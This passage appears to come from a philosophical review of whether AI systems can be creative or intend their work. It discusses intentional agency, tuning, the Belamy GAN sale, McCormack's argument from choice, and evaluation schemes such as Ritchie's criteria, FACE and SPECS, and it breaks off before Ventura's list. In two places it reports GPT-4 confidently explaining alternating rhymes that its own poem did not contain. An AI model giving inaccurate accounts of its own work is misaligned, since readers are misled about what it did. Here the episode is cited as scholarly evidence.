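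This objection requires too much foresight of humans. Allen's chemist did not foresee the cracks in her coating either, and under both accounts of intention she would get credit for them if they solved her problem. The relevant difference is that she took the steps that led to the cracks, whereas the user of a language model takes almost none of the steps that lead to the poem. Langland-Hassan's intention determined little beyond the topic when he asked GPT-4 to suggest a prompt for "an interesting image about creativity, imagination, and AI" and pasted the answer into the image generator Midjourney.

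Langland-Hassan's argument about the programmers is better than the appeal to foresight. If someone makes a picture by following a complete list of if-then instructions, whoever wrote the list has already done the creative work. Nobody writes such a list for a neural network, which learns patterns in training that may be impossible to put into words. Some theorists reply that the intention is spread across everyone involved, with no one person having all of it. This describes a film crew quite well, because the crew has a director or at least discusses what film it is making, but most people whose writing ended up in the training data never intended to contribute to a poem. The case for borrowed intentions is much stronger when an artist trains a small model on material she chose herself, an exception that Pearson and colleagues allow.

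### Positions that count models as creative

The psychologist Teresa Amabile would avoid these disputes by judging the product. In her words, "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". If they find a poem novel for its domain and appropriate to its purpose, the poem is creative whoever or whatever wrote it. One objection is that Gaut's spilled painting would then be creative too. Amabile could reply, as Currie and Turner do, that the painting is creative but the visitor deserves no praise. According to Paul and Stokes, however, she did consider the process in 1996, when she argued that creative production must be heuristic, meaning that the maker had no clear and readily identifiable path to the solution.

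The product view is most plausible as a rule for judging works. Competition judges, for example, can reasonably rank anonymous poems. But most of the philosophical dispute is about whether authors are creative, and judges can't determine that from a single good poem. The author might have copied it or written it by luck, or might be unable to write another.

Models might also meet the intentional agency condition by being conscious. Pearson and colleagues know of nobody who has defended this at length, but Langland-Hassan asks how anyone knows that models are not conscious, and points out that GPT-4's denials were weak evidence because its developers had built in guardrails against saying it was. McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that the only justifiable position is that nobody knows, because theorists who think consciousness requires biology and those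 who think the right functional organisation is enough both read more into the evidence than it supports.

McClelland does not think creativity requires consciousness. In his 2026 paper, *Does artificial creativity require artificial consciousness?*, he accepts that AI can be creative without intentional agency, as Pearson and colleagues report. If creativity did require consciousness, and if McClelland is right that nobody can know whether a machine is conscious, then nobody could know whether any machine is creative, and confident denials would be unjustified.

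A less radical position is that a system can have intentions without being conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are entitled to attribute goals to a system, whether a person or a chess computer, when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) proposes a minimal model of intentional agency that does not take humans as its standard. McClelland (2026) expects a stalemate over definitions of this kind, because supporters of machine creativity can adopt them, and opponents can reject them, without losing anything.

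The stalemate looks less complete once the two purposes of the intention condition are separated. One is to exclude accidents, which goal direction does without consciousness. When a Qwen-3 model finds its way back to its original rhyme from an altered beginning, the rhyme is not an accident like spilled paint. The other purpose is to explain why creative makers deserve praise. Goal direction cannot explain this, since a thermostat also adjusts its behaviour to reach a result and nobody thinks it deserves praise. So people who think creativity essentially involves credit have a reason to demand more than goal direction, while people who only want to exclude accidents do not.

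In *Can AI create with flair* (2026), Helliwell asks whether a machine could have flair, which she describes as one of Gaut's three conditions for creativity, along with value and originality. She argues that AI could have flair if skill can take the place of understanding. This leaves open whether skill is possible without understanding, and whether flair requires agency anyway.

Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain its choices in a twelve-line poem it had written for him. The lines rhymed in pairs, but GPT-4 said at length that it had used alternating rhymes to create "unity and balance". It may therefore have had the skill to rhyme without understanding what it had done. Human artists also give poor accounts of their work, so this hardly shows that GPT-4 lacked flair. It does show that a fluent explanation is not good evidence of understanding. Newer models' greater accuracy would not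 show that their explanations describe how they wrote the poem.

Agency is probably the harder of Helliwell's two issues. Gaut's flair begins with a purpose, and a language model gets its purpose from a prompt. Another of Helliwell's papers, *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, sets out the argument that creativity requires agency, agency requires intentional action, and intentional action requires mental states that machines seem unlikely to have. She thinks this argument against AI creativity is less clear than it looks. Gaut's exclusions are not much of an obstacle either. A language model doesn't try every possible poem, and no programmer gave it rules for writing one. Models that discard a weak draft and write a better one seem to do some evaluation. Current models arguably have flair if it means only the absence of the four cases Gaut excludes, but if it means acting as an agent who understands,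 the dispute over agency remains unresolved.

Langland-Hassan would replace the requirement of agency with the idea of tuning. A guitar tuned to an open chord sounds harmonious when strummed. The harmony is no accident, although the guitar did not intend it. Similarly, training tunes a neural network's millions of parameters, and genes and experience have tuned Neil Young. A song can result from this tuning without being intentional or accidental.

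Tuning handles the spilled paint well, but it is too permissive as a test of creativity. A music box is very well tuned, and it plays the same waltz every time. Pearson and colleagues raise this problem when they say a system might express its tuning in "cookie-cutter" outputs. They also point out that a single output cannot show whether a system is tuned. Langland-Hassan could reply that he never meant tuning to replace novelty and value, and that the music box fails because its waltz isn't new. This reply seems sufficient, and it makes tuning a condition on the process, in addition to the two standard conditions on the product.

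His own doubt about models is unrelated to intention. People are interested in what a song expresses about the person who wrote it, and a model trained on nearly everything on the internet may have no individual point of view to express. He expects that smaller models trained on carefully chosen material might do better.

### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues build their own theory on the idea of tuning. They start from Boden, who called creativity an "ability" to produce things that meet her criteria of novelty, surprise and value. They say that calling a system creative means inferring that its internal organisation gives it this ability. The system must already have produced at least one novel and valuable thing and, other things being equal, be able to do so again in a goal-directed, non-random way. A monkey that types a good poem by chance doesn't have this ability, nor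 does a broken machine that made one lovely picture before it failed.

Nobody can observe the ability directly, so people have to infer it from signs:

- **Repetition.** The system keeps producing good new things. If a black box produced one masterpiece after another, people would call it creative even if it could not explain anything.
- **Controlled unpredictability.** Its outputs neither repeat a formula nor look random.
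- **Prior intention.** It announces what it is going to make and then makes it.
- **Explanation.** It can say afterwards how and why it made the thing.
- **Design.** Somebody built it to produce new and valuable things.
- **Responsiveness.** It changes its approach when something gets in the way, such as a reader who complains that a story is dull.

None of these signs is necessary, and they can add up in different combinations. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, which limits the evidence from repetition, but *Wuthering Heights* contains many smaller creative feats, and biographical documents show that she planned it carefully. Pearson and colleagues infer that she could have written another good novel if she had lived longer.

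The theory accounts for the spilled paint without mentioning consciousness, since the visitor could not do it again. It also explains why intention seems so important for humans, because people can usually find out a lot about what another person was trying to do, and this is excellent evidence of ability. Pearson and colleagues think machines and nature seem less creative than people because observers know less about how they work. This could be tested by checking whether people become more willing to call a model creative as they learn more about how it composes, though learning how a magic trick works often has the opposite effect.

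Pearson and colleagues replace praise with approval. People approve of a way of being organised that tends to produce new and valuable things, and when a human being has it, they usually express their approval as praise. This is a neat solution, but it weakens the claim it was meant to preserve. Paul and Stokes said that "creative" assigns credit to someone who deserves it, which is a stronger claim than that people like creativity.

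Two of the signs, controlled unpredictability and responsiveness, are less informative about language models than Pearson and colleagues suppose. They see controlled unpredictability in how rarely models give the same answer twice, and attribute this partly to human input that continually changes a model's parameters. But the parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use a model, and most of the variety comes from random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of it without obviously making the model less able to write a good poem. They also cite generative adversarial networks as responsive because these networks evaluate their outputs and refine them to fit the prompt. In the basic method, however, there is no prompt, and the discriminator evaluates outputs only during training. A language model that revises a story after a complaint is a better example of responsiveness.

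### What the ability account explains

The list of signs gives people grounds for calling something creative, but it doesn't establish what makes it creative. Doctors can diagnose measles from several symptoms, none of which every patient has, but nobody has measles without the virus. Similarly, a defender of the intentional agency condition could accept every sign on the list and say that the signs indicate conscious intention. People can reasonably infer creativity without knowing about an intention, but creativity may still require one.

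So the case against the condition has to rest on the claim that creativity is only an ability to produce new and valuable things in a goal-directed way. Pearson and colleagues support this claim mainly by appealing to how people talk, including a rise in the phrase "creative AI" in books and news. Yet they criticise defenders of the condition for relying on intuitions about language. They acknowledge the limits of their own evidence. Current usage is some evidence if the dispute is about an ordinary word, but it cannot show that people who call AI creative have noticed something about machines that Gaut missed.

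The account also explains little about how creativity works. Pearson and colleagues identify the ability by what it produces, and they call whatever inside the system is responsible its "functional organisation". This is like explaining that someone swims well because her body is organised in a way that enables her to swim well. That is true, and it distinguishes her from someone who once drifted ashore by luck, but it doesn't describe her technique. A theory of creativity probably needs to describe the mechanism, at least if it is going to deal with Gaut's mechanical search, although a theory of when to attribute creativity does not. A program that tests every compound on a long list can repeatedly find new and valuable drugs, and pursue a goal throughout. It seems to have creative ability as Pearson and colleagues define it, which may be the right verdict, but they would have to defend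 it.

Pearson and colleagues gloss "goal-directed" as "non-random", but the two terms differ in meaning, and the difference affects what counts as creative. The sky often produces a beautiful sunset unlike any before it, through physical processes that are not random in the way a monkey's typing is. If "goal-directed" means only "non-random", the sky has creative ability, and the sentence that Paul and Stokes thought was nonsense is true. The sky lacks this ability if "goal-directed" means that the process is organised towards a result and adjusts when something blocks it. But evolution may then lack it too, since Pearson and colleagues call evolution blind, and they wanted a theory that would allow people to call it creative.

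The stricter reading is better, even though it also excludes evolution. It excludes the paint, the sunset and the monkey because none of these processes would have corrected itself if the result had been going badly. On this reading, Pearson and colleagues remove conscious intention from creativity but keep goal direction, the weakest of the four senses of intention. Their premise is that AI systems cannot represent an output before producing it, even approximately. That is hard to reconcile with Lindsey and colleagues' finding of signs of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the line began. But the theory doesn't need that premise, because a system could have the ability with or without a plan.

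## McCormack and colleagues on intention in computer-generated art

On 25 October 2018, Christie's in New York sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a blurred picture of a fictional man, for US$432,500, against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018) reports that an anonymous bidder bought it by telephone. The seller was Obvious, a group of three people in Paris with backgrounds in machine learning, business and economics, who had produced the image with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The name "Belamy" is a pun on the surname of Ian Goodfellow, who developed GANs with colleagues in 2014, since *bel ami* is roughly "good fellow" in French.

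Christie's presented the sale as the birth of "a new medium" and asked whether the author was a human or an algorithm. *Fool the Discriminator*, an essay in the London Review of Books, recounts the more ordinary dispute about authorship that soon followed. Most of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had put it online for anyone to use. Euronews (2018) reported that Barrat had written it at 17 and had asked Obvious for credit after seeing the pictures for sale that April. The licence allowed Obvious to use the code, and Barrat had built on other people's work too, but Barrat got no share of the money.

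The sale prompted McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019) to revisit half a century of debate about computer art in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* and ask whether GANs had changed anything. They work at SensiLab, a research group at Monash University in Melbourne, and Jon McCormack also makes art with generative programs. They conclude that GANs have changed little and that such programs have no intention to make art. The paper is a review, and its argument about intention takes up only three paragraphs, but many people share the intuition behind it.

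### Two kinds of autonomy

The argument starts from Boden's distinction between physical and intentional autonomy in her 2010 book *Creativity and Art*. A living body has physical autonomy when it keeps its own temperature steady. Boden associates this kind with self-organisation, in which order arises from the interaction of many parts without anyone arranging them. The "self" in "self-organisation" refers only to those impersonal parts. Intentional autonomy, typified by human free will, requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

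Artists have long valued programs with the first kind of autonomy because they produce things the artist would not have thought of. According to McCormack and colleagues, people often mistakenly credit these programs with the second kind as well. A GAN has a little of the first kind, since it forms its own statistical model of the training pictures, within tight limits. McCormack and colleagues find no evidence that it has any of the second. They write that "An AI created this artwork" might be literally true but attributes hardly more agency than "a word processor created a letter".

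That comparison goes too far, because a GAN has much more influence on the result than a word processor does, even if it may have no more intention. A word processor leaves the content of the letter to the writer, whereas the network determined the details of a face that nobody at Obvious had designed. The same paper says that Photoshop users keep most of the creative agency, but that agency shifts towards the algorithm as deep learning software becomes harder to understand.

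### The argument from choice

The argument about intention goes roughly as follows:

1. A human artist's free will includes the ability to decide not to make art, or not to be an artist.
2. A program built to generate art has no choice but to generate it.
3. So the program lacks intentional autonomy.
4. It also lacks the mental states that might lead it to consider making art in the first place, so it has no intention to make art.

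McCormack and colleagues compare programs that generate art to slaves, born into the service of their creators. They also say that the programs lack "the intentional stance", Dennett's term for predicting a system by attributing goals to it. This misuses the term, because the observer takes the stance, not the system. They presumably mean that the programs have no beliefs or desires, but Dennett's view alone doesn't support that claim.

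In *Heroic vs Collaborative AI for the Arts*, d'Inverno and McCormack (2015) used an earlier version of the argument for a different purpose. They tried to explain why audiences might never value art by machines, however good it was. They argued that people engage with art partly because somebody chose to make it, and that a machine programmed to make art cannot choose. They considered the reply that biology has programmed humans too, much as it disposes the male bowerbird to build a beautiful structure to attract a mate. They answered that becoming an artist, and understanding what art means in a society, is more nuanced than a genetic predisposition. This is true, but it makes the difference between people and machines a matter of complexity, which a more complex machine might overcome.

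In the 2019 paper, McCormack and colleagues make a separate argument about novelty, based on mimicry. GANs learn only from examples, often digitised pictures by well-known artists, whereas human artists also learn from nature, sounds, conversations and feelings. McCormack and colleagues therefore compare GANs to flowers that lure pollinators by imitating the signals of other flowers. In their view, the networks borrow features people already value in art and do not search on their own for new means of expression. If both arguments succeed, a GAN's pictures are neither intentional nor particularly novel.

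### What they concede

McCormack and colleagues say that nothing in principle rules out intentional autonomy in an artificial system, and neither argument is meant to show otherwise. McCormack had held this position for some time. The philosopher Anthony O'Hear argued in 1995 that art must communicate human experience, so anything a machine communicates is parasitic on what people have made. In their reply, *Ten Questions Concerning Generative Computer Art* (2012), McCormack, Bown and colleagues saw no reason to dismiss the possibility that a machine and a person could share experiences worth communicating.

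The other concession is about authorship. A program that changes itself in response to outside stimuli can do things its programmer neither anticipated nor designed. In their 2019 paper, McCormack and colleagues say common sense should recognise such a program as at least a partial author in these cases. For existing systems, though, they emphasise people. A GAN picture's authors include whoever wrote the software, whoever trained and adjusted it, and possibly artists whose work features prominently in the training data.

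McCormack and colleagues treat authorship as a status that a society grants, which makes it mostly consistent to call something an author while denying that it intends anything. Albert Namatjira, one of the first Indigenous Australian artists to paint landscapes in a European style, became an Australian citizen in 1957 partly, they suggest, because white Australians admired his paintings. He left the copyright to relatives who did not have the same legal standing, and the state sold it to a private investor without consulting them. In 1984 the US Copyright Office listed a program called Racter as the author of a book of prose and poetry, though not as the copyright claimant, without needing to examine the program's intentions.

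But if authorship is a status, granting it to a program is not evidence that the program intends anything. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people perceiving AI as a collaborative partner and AI actually having authorship or creative agency.

### Whose goals a program serves

Most of McCormack's other work is about how people and programs divide creative work, and it contains a better argument than the one about choosing to be an artist. In *Creative Agency*, Bown and McCormack (2009) argued that creativity was a confusing goal for people building artificial systems, because it is hard to separate what the system contributes from what its designers, its users and the surrounding art world contribute. They proposed studying creative agency instead, which they saw as common to nature, cultures, individuals and computers. In *Ten Questions* this idea became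 a continuum, along which the computer goes from tool to assistant, collaborator and finally artist. The human's control and intention shrink as the computer's share of the agency grows.

A continuum of this kind measures influence on the result, not whether the machine has aims. Wind strongly influences the sound of a wind chime but has no aims. To account for aims, d'Inverno and McCormack use a framework that Michael Luck and d'Inverno published in 1995. It defines an object as anything that can change its environment. An object is an agent while it serves a goal, so a paintbrush is an agent while a painter is using it. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from its own motivations.

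They apply this to AARON, Harold Cohen's painting program. Nobody intervened once AARON had started a picture, so in one sense it was autonomous. But Cohen kept rewriting the code to produce new kinds of behaviour, and kept only the best of its many pictures. D'Inverno and McCormack conclude that the artistic motivations were Cohen's, which makes AARON an agent but not an autonomous one.

This argument is about whether a program's goals are its own, and it is clearer than the argument from choice because it identifies what AARON lacked. Even if somebody knew how to give a program its own goals, they might choose not to. D'Inverno and McCormack suspect that most artists would not want a program with its own artistic ambitions. They describe the Reflexive Looper, which records a guitarist and plays back bass lines, chords and solos so that the guitarist can jam with copies of himself. They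 think it works well because it has no musical intentions of its own. The developers of many commercial models likewise want them to serve the user.

But an agent can have intentions while serving somebody else's goals. D'Inverno and McCormack mention in passing that Damien Hirst's assistants are autonomous people whose work will always embody Hirst's goals. An assistant who paints a row of coloured spots surely intends to paint them.

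### Whether artists must be free not to be artists

The assistants could resign, so a harder case for the argument from choice is David Drake, an enslaved potter in South Carolina who signed large storage jars in the decades before the American Civil War and wrote short poems, often couplets, on some of them. Drake was not free to give up pottery, yet he plainly made the jars intentionally. The poems are even clearer evidence of intention, since it is unlikely that anyone ordered them. If the comparison between programs and slaves is apt, it suggests the opposite of what McCormack and colleagues use it to show, because enslaved people have made a great deal of intentional art.

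They could answer that Drake lacked permission to stop but could still want to. He could have wished for another life, or refused to work and suffered for it, whereas a GAN has no wishes that could conflict with making pictures. This is a fair answer and it improves the argument, but it changes the requirement from being free not to make art to having desires that could compete with making it.

Even that seems more than intention requires. Some painters say they could never have done anything else, and we still think they painted intentionally. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a neuroscientist has secretly arranged to make a painter paint if she ever decides to stop. She never decides to stop, so the neuroscientist never interferes. The painter could not have avoided painting,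 but she intended every picture. Frankfurt's critics dispute whether such cases leave a person with no alternatives. That dispute is mostly about responsibility, though, and it is hard to see why intending a picture should require more freedom than being responsible for it.

The ability to refuse would not be enough for intention either. An image service that blocks certain words in a prompt refuses to make some pictures, and so does a program that flips a virtual coin before it starts. The Painting Fool has refused to paint portraits, and today's language models decline some requests for poems. D'Inverno and McCormack anticipated this in a footnote, where they say that programming a machine to make the choice does not get around the fundamental problem. They don't explain why, but presumably they think the choice would still be the programmer's. If so, the problem is that the machine's reasons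 for choosing come from somebody else, rather than that it cannot choose, and the argument from choice becomes the argument about AARON.

McCormack and colleagues are slightly more lenient in their 2019 paper. They write that a program with this kind of autonomy might have to choose to make art and "not be explicitly programmed to do so". Nobody writes explicit rules that tell a language model when to decline to write a poem, but its developers do train it to decline some things, as parents teach children to do. The word "explicitly" may therefore allow more programs to meet this condition than McCormack and colleagues intended.

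A simpler argument, which doesn't require settling what free will is, supports their conclusion about the GANs of 2019. A trained generator makes each picture in a single pass. It does not compare the half-finished face with anything, and it cannot correct a badly placed eye. The training process adjusted towards a result, but the finished generator does not, so it lacks even goal direction. It therefore has no intention in any of the four senses.

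This simpler argument does not extend to every trained model. Qwen-3 models can recover their original rhyme after researchers alter the beginning of a line, which the Belamy network could not do. The models did not choose to be poets, but that is no more reason to deny that they were aiming at the rhyme than it would be for a schoolchild assigned a couplet for homework.

### Intentions that form during the work

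McCormack's most recent account of how people create is also hard to reconcile with the argument from choice. In *Does AI Herald the End of Creative Coding?*, McCormack and Krol (2026) ask what happens when artists who write programs to produce images or sounds have a coding agent (an AI system that writes and debugs software from plain instructions) do the programming for them. They compare code to a potter's clay. Artists rarely just carry out a finished idea. They try something, see what it does and change their minds, and their intention develops along the way. So an artist who hands over the coding gives up part of the process that would have formed the idea.

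In *Is Writing Prompts Really Making Art?*, McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and colleagues (2023) raised similar doubts about image generators. They questioned the companies' claim to have brought art to anyone who can type, arguing that language can describe only so much and that prompting lacks the physical engagement with materials that other arts have.

This is a plausible view of human artists, and close to Peacocke's idea that a composer refines a piece she cannot yet hum. But if intentions form through work on a material, it is less clear that a machine has to want to make art before it begins. A coding agent can write a program, run it, inspect the picture and revise the code. McCormack and Krol do not consider whether an intention could form in the agent as it does this. They could say that a potter cares how the pot turns out and the agent does not, but that would again be a claim about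 goal ownership, and would not show that the agent's revisions have no direction.

### What was true only of the networks of 2019

The claim about mimicry depended heavily on the technology, and even in 2019 it was too broad. McCormack and colleagues include the creative adversarial network, a 2017 system by Ahmed Elgammal and others, among their examples of GANs that imitate valued features of existing art. Its designers trained it to depart from established styles by rewarding the generator for pictures that passed as art but were hard to assign to any known style. The system had no aim of its own, since the designers chose that objective, but it was doing more than copying existing styles.

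Later methods weaken the claim further. Diffusion models can produce images that differ from anything in their training data, and researchers partly understand why. McCormack and Krol acknowledge that the later stages of training move a language model's output away from the average of what it first learned, but they still describe the output of models trained directly on human art as "statistical mash-ups". They think coding agents might make more original work if the agents can code creatively, because the programs an agent writes can in principle do anything a computer can do.

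The 2019 paper also called the training collection tiny compared with human experience, which was fair for a network trained on portraits. A current language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including a vast number of conversations about nature, love and grief. It has not lived through any of these things, so the paper's point about experience still applies, even though the training collection is no longer tiny.

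In *Mimetic Poet*, McCormack, Wilson and colleagues (2024) extend the denial of intention to language models. They say that a language model cannot begin a conversation because it lacks intention, and that each output is a statistical accumulation of the intentions of everyone whose writing was in the training data. The first claim confuses having intentions with taking the initiative. A witness who speaks only when questioned may intend every word, and a timer can start a conversation without intending anything. Developers can also let a language model act without waiting for a person, and researchers have run agents with no task at all. The second claim concerns the origin of the model's material, which does not settle whether the model directs that material towards anything, since a human poet's words and forms also come from other people.

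The device in the same study gives better evidence about whose intentions are involved. Users arranged magnetic words into a short poem, and OpenAI's GPT-4 replied on a small screen. Fourteen people in the laboratory composed 413 poems in two weeks. Six of them later joined a discussion, and most agreed that the "analogy" setting came closest to the kind of reply they wanted. One said it felt "the closest to poetry". For that setting, the researchers had written hidden instructions for GPT-4 to recast the poem in terms of another discipline, and then to repeat the result but "obscure it further". The researchers therefore decided that the replies should be mysterious, although GPT-4 chose the words. The group was too small for its preference to mean much, but the example shows how easily a reader could credit a model with an artistic aim that somebody else had written into a prompt.

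McCormack and colleagues quote Boden's remark that an artist who will work in any style a customer asks for gets no credit for artistic integrity. This objection has become stronger since 2019, because current models will work in any style requested, while the Belamy network could produce only one kind of picture. It may be a good reason to deny that current models have an artistic voice, but it doesn't show that they lack intentions. A session guitarist plays in whatever style the producer asks for and still means to play the notes.

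## Criteria for telling a creative system from a merely reactive one

A player piano can play in whatever style a customer chooses, but the holes in the paper roll determine which notes sound and when. The piano is merely reactive because it has no aim or judgement of its own. Computational creativity researchers have proposed many schemes for evaluating programs. These might help to separate creative systems from reactive ones, but most are better at detecting novelty than intention. In a survey of evaluation methods, Lamb (2018) also warns that many have little grounding in the psychology or philosophy of human creativity.

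### Ritchie's criteria

*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) sets out eighteen criteria for judging a program by its output alone. People rate each output from 0 to 1 for typicality (how clearly it belongs to the intended kind) and value (how good it is). Ritchie included typicality because programs at the time often failed to produce anything readers would recognise as a poem or a joke. Evaluators also compare the output with the inspiring set, the examples that influenced the program's construction.

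Suppose a programmer builds a haiku program from 50 published haiku, and it writes 100 poems. Judges rate the poems, the evaluators decide how high a rating has to be to count as "typical" or "good", and the poems fall into four groups:

| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Untypical | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the poems, 70 per cent are recognisably haiku and 40 per cent are good. The ten good but untypical poems are the most interesting because they succeed without following the norms of the form. They make up a tenth of all the poems and a quarter of the good ones.

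Now suppose that 20 of the good, typical poems are word-for-word copies from the inspiring set. Without them, 80 new poems remain, and only 20 of those, or 25 per cent, are good. Ritchie's last and most demanding criterion is

|{*x* ∈ *R* − *I* : val(*x*) ≥ γ and typ(*x*) ≤ β}| / |*R* − *I*| > θ

where *R* is the set of outputs, *I* is the inspiring set, γ and β are the cut-offs for "good" and "untypical", and θ is the pass mark. In words, a large enough share of the new poems must be both good and untypical. Here the share is 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent.

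These figures change easily. If the program changed one word in each of the 20 copies, all of them would count as new, and the share of new poems that are good would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. Ritchie recognised this weakness and suggested excluding everything within a certain distance of an example, but then someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two poems. The figures also depend on the cut-offs. When Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to 168 outputs of WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse, 24 per cent of the verses counted as good with a cut-off of 0.7, and 68 per cent did with a cut-off of 0.3.

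Some of Ritchie's eighteen criteria reward typical poems and others reward atypical ones, so choosing among them partly means deciding what counts as creative. Ritchie did not intend evaluators to add up all eighteen results.

Ritchie deliberately ignored how programs work, because people usually judge human artists without knowing what went on in their minds. Also, if researchers defined creativity as the use of a certain mechanism, they could no longer test whether that mechanism leads to creativity. As a result, the criteria measure novelty but not intention. As Ritchie acknowledges, they cannot distinguish random generation from any other method.

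Two of the additions Ritchie discusses come closer to separating creative systems from reactive ones. One is a test for whether a designer has tuned a program to produce particular results. Evaluators remove a piece of the program's knowledge and see which good outputs disappear. If only items from the inspiring set disappear, the designer probably added that knowledge to reproduce them. The other is to have the program rate its own poems and check whether its ratings agree with those of human judges. A random generator could not do this, but a program could do it and still not use its ratings when writing.

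Jordanous (2022) reports that researchers now seldom use Ritchie's criteria, which others had criticised for ignoring process.

### The creative tripod

Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, makes that criticism with a story about an exhibition called "Dots 2008". A visitor sees two paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend. Its colour shows how the artist feels about that friend, and its position shows how close they are. The other artist says the dots are random. The visitor comes back to buy the first painting, can't tell which it is, and buys neither. Colton thinks this is perfectly reasonable. If so, a scheme that has to rate the two paintings equally leaves out something people care about.

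Colton proposes that people will see a program as creative only if it shows skill, appreciation and imagination, which he calls the creative tripod. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiche. Harold Cohen's painting program AARON fails on appreciation, because Cohen, not the program, decided which pictures were worth keeping. Colton was willing to call the evolutionary art program NEvAr creative when it ran unaided, because it used a formula to score its own images.

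But Colton does not require a program to devise its own scoring formula, so a program can show appreciation in his sense while relying entirely on its designer's standards. The tripod therefore tests for something like goal direction and, through imagination, for some novelty, but not for whether the goals are the program's own.

In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura imagines a program called RASTER that arguably satisfies both Ritchie's and Colton's criteria. RASTER fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with black and white at random. It compares the result with a randomly chosen picture from the web, converted to black and white, and starts again unless the two nearly match. Anything it outputs will therefore look like a real scene. Most of Ritchie's criteria do not apply, because RASTER has no inspiring set and a single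 rating serves for both typicality and value, but it passes the three that do. Ventura argues that RASTER also has Colton's tripod, because the random search is imaginative, the comparison is appreciative, and showing only recognisable images is skilful.

Ventura still thinks RASTER is definitely not creative, and suggests adding a requirement of efficiency. This would exclude RASTER, which searches blindly through more than 10^47,000 possible images. But RASTER has more serious problems than slowness. Its output is nearly a copy of a picture on the web, and counts as new only because the web pictures did not guide the search. It also works like Kauppinen's Anna and Belle, with one part making blind suggestions and the other accepting or rejecting them. Colton could reasonably refuse to call the blind part imaginative.

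### The FACE model

Colton and two colleagues introduced the FACE model in 2011 to describe how much of the creative work a program does. Colton and Wiggins explain that evaluators list which of four things the program generates:

- Framing is an account of how and why the program made the work.
- An aesthetic is a standard for judging works.
- A concept is an idea or form that particular works can follow.
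- An expression is a particular example of a concept.

For a haiku program, a poem would be an expression and a new verse form would be a concept. A rule for preferring some poems over others would be an aesthetic, and a note about the poem would be framing. Programs can also invent a new method for producing any of these four, which makes eight kinds of generative act.

Colton and others used the model to guide their work on a program that wrote poems based on newspaper articles. At first the program filled in templates, which produced only expressions. They then had it write its own templates, invent an aesthetic from the article and the mood of the day, and comment on how and why it had turned the article into a poem. The program then performed all four kinds of act in the model, but its poems got worse.

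When a program takes over more of the creative decisions, its output doesn't improve at first. Colton and Wiggins call this the latent heat effect, because ice at its melting point doesn't get warmer at first when it is heated. If the program writes poems, a judge who looked only at the poems would conclude that its developers had wasted their time. A judge can also overrate a program because of selection. If a programmer publishes only the best of every thousand poems, readers may admire the program for decisions that the programmer made.

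FACE comes closer than Ritchie's criteria or the tripod to testing whose goals a program pursues, because a program that invents its own aesthetic is no longer just applying its designer's. It does not directly test whether the poems are new. A program can also lengthen its list of generative acts with trivial ones. For example, it could pick "prefer poems with many vowels" at random, which would be an aesthetic of a sort. Framing is especially weak evidence of intention. GPT-4 gave Langland-Hassan a fluent account of alternating rhymes that its poem did not contain, and Colton and Wiggins accept some fiction in a program's commentary.

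### SPECS and the components of creativity

In *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, Jordanous proposes SPECS, a procedure that doesn't commit evaluators to one definition of creativity. Evaluators first state what it means for the system in question to be creative, then derive standards from that statement and test the system against them. In *Evaluating the creativity of computational musical improvisation systems*, Jordanous used SPECS to evaluate four programs that improvise jazz.

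To give evaluators a starting point, Jordanous and Keller (2016), in *Modelling Creativity*, looked for common themes in research on creativity. They collected 30 papers on the nature of creativity, most of them heavily cited, published between 1950 and 2009. For comparison, they collected 60 highly cited papers on other subjects, from the same years and disciplines, that contained no word beginning with "creat". They looked for words that were unexpectedly common in the creativity papers. Those papers made up about 30 per cent of the text, so if a word occurred 100 times in total, about 30 of those occurrences would be expected in them. If 80 were, the word would count as strongly associated with creativity.

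Jordanous and Keller found 694 words associated with creativity. "Thinking" had the strongest association, and "originality" and "plan" were in the top twenty. Software grouped the words by how similarly people use them in ordinary written English. For example, "concept" and "idea" can both be the object of "apply". Jordanous and Keller then examined the groups and identified fourteen components of creativity.

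*Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* lists fourteen components of creativity, one of which is "intention and emotional involvement". Five others describe the creator: intelligence, competence in the domain, independence, persistence, and an ability to cope with uncertainty. Four describe the process: spontaneous or subconscious processing, evaluation, experimentation, and gradual development. The rest are originality, value, producing results, and communicating with other people.

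That intention is on this list is evidence that researchers consider it relevant to creativity, but not that creativity requires it. Researchers who argued that creativity has nothing to do with intention would also use the word often. Jordanous and Keller allowed for words' negative associations when they examined the groups by hand, but a component still only names a theme. They also think that different examples of creativity may share different components, as members of a family share different features, so no single component is compulsory. The list also combines intention with emotional involvement in one component, which is unhelpful because a program might be goal-directed without having any emotion.

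SPECS can therefore test novelty, intention, both or neither, depending on what the evaluators write down at the start. In *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, Colton, Pease and colleagues regard creativity as an "essentially contested" concept, one whose proper use people will always dispute. If they are right, a procedure can do no more than make evaluators reveal their assumptions, so this flexibility is not a failure to answer the question, though some people will see it as one. A reader who learns that a jazz program is "creative" can still check whether the evaluators required it to mean anything by its solos.

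### Ventura's ranking

In *Mere Generation*, Ventura makes intention an explicit part of the assessment. For each of seven types of program, he considers whether the output is novel, whether it is valuable, and whether either of these is intentional, meaning that it results from the system's having a goal. All seven write haiku:

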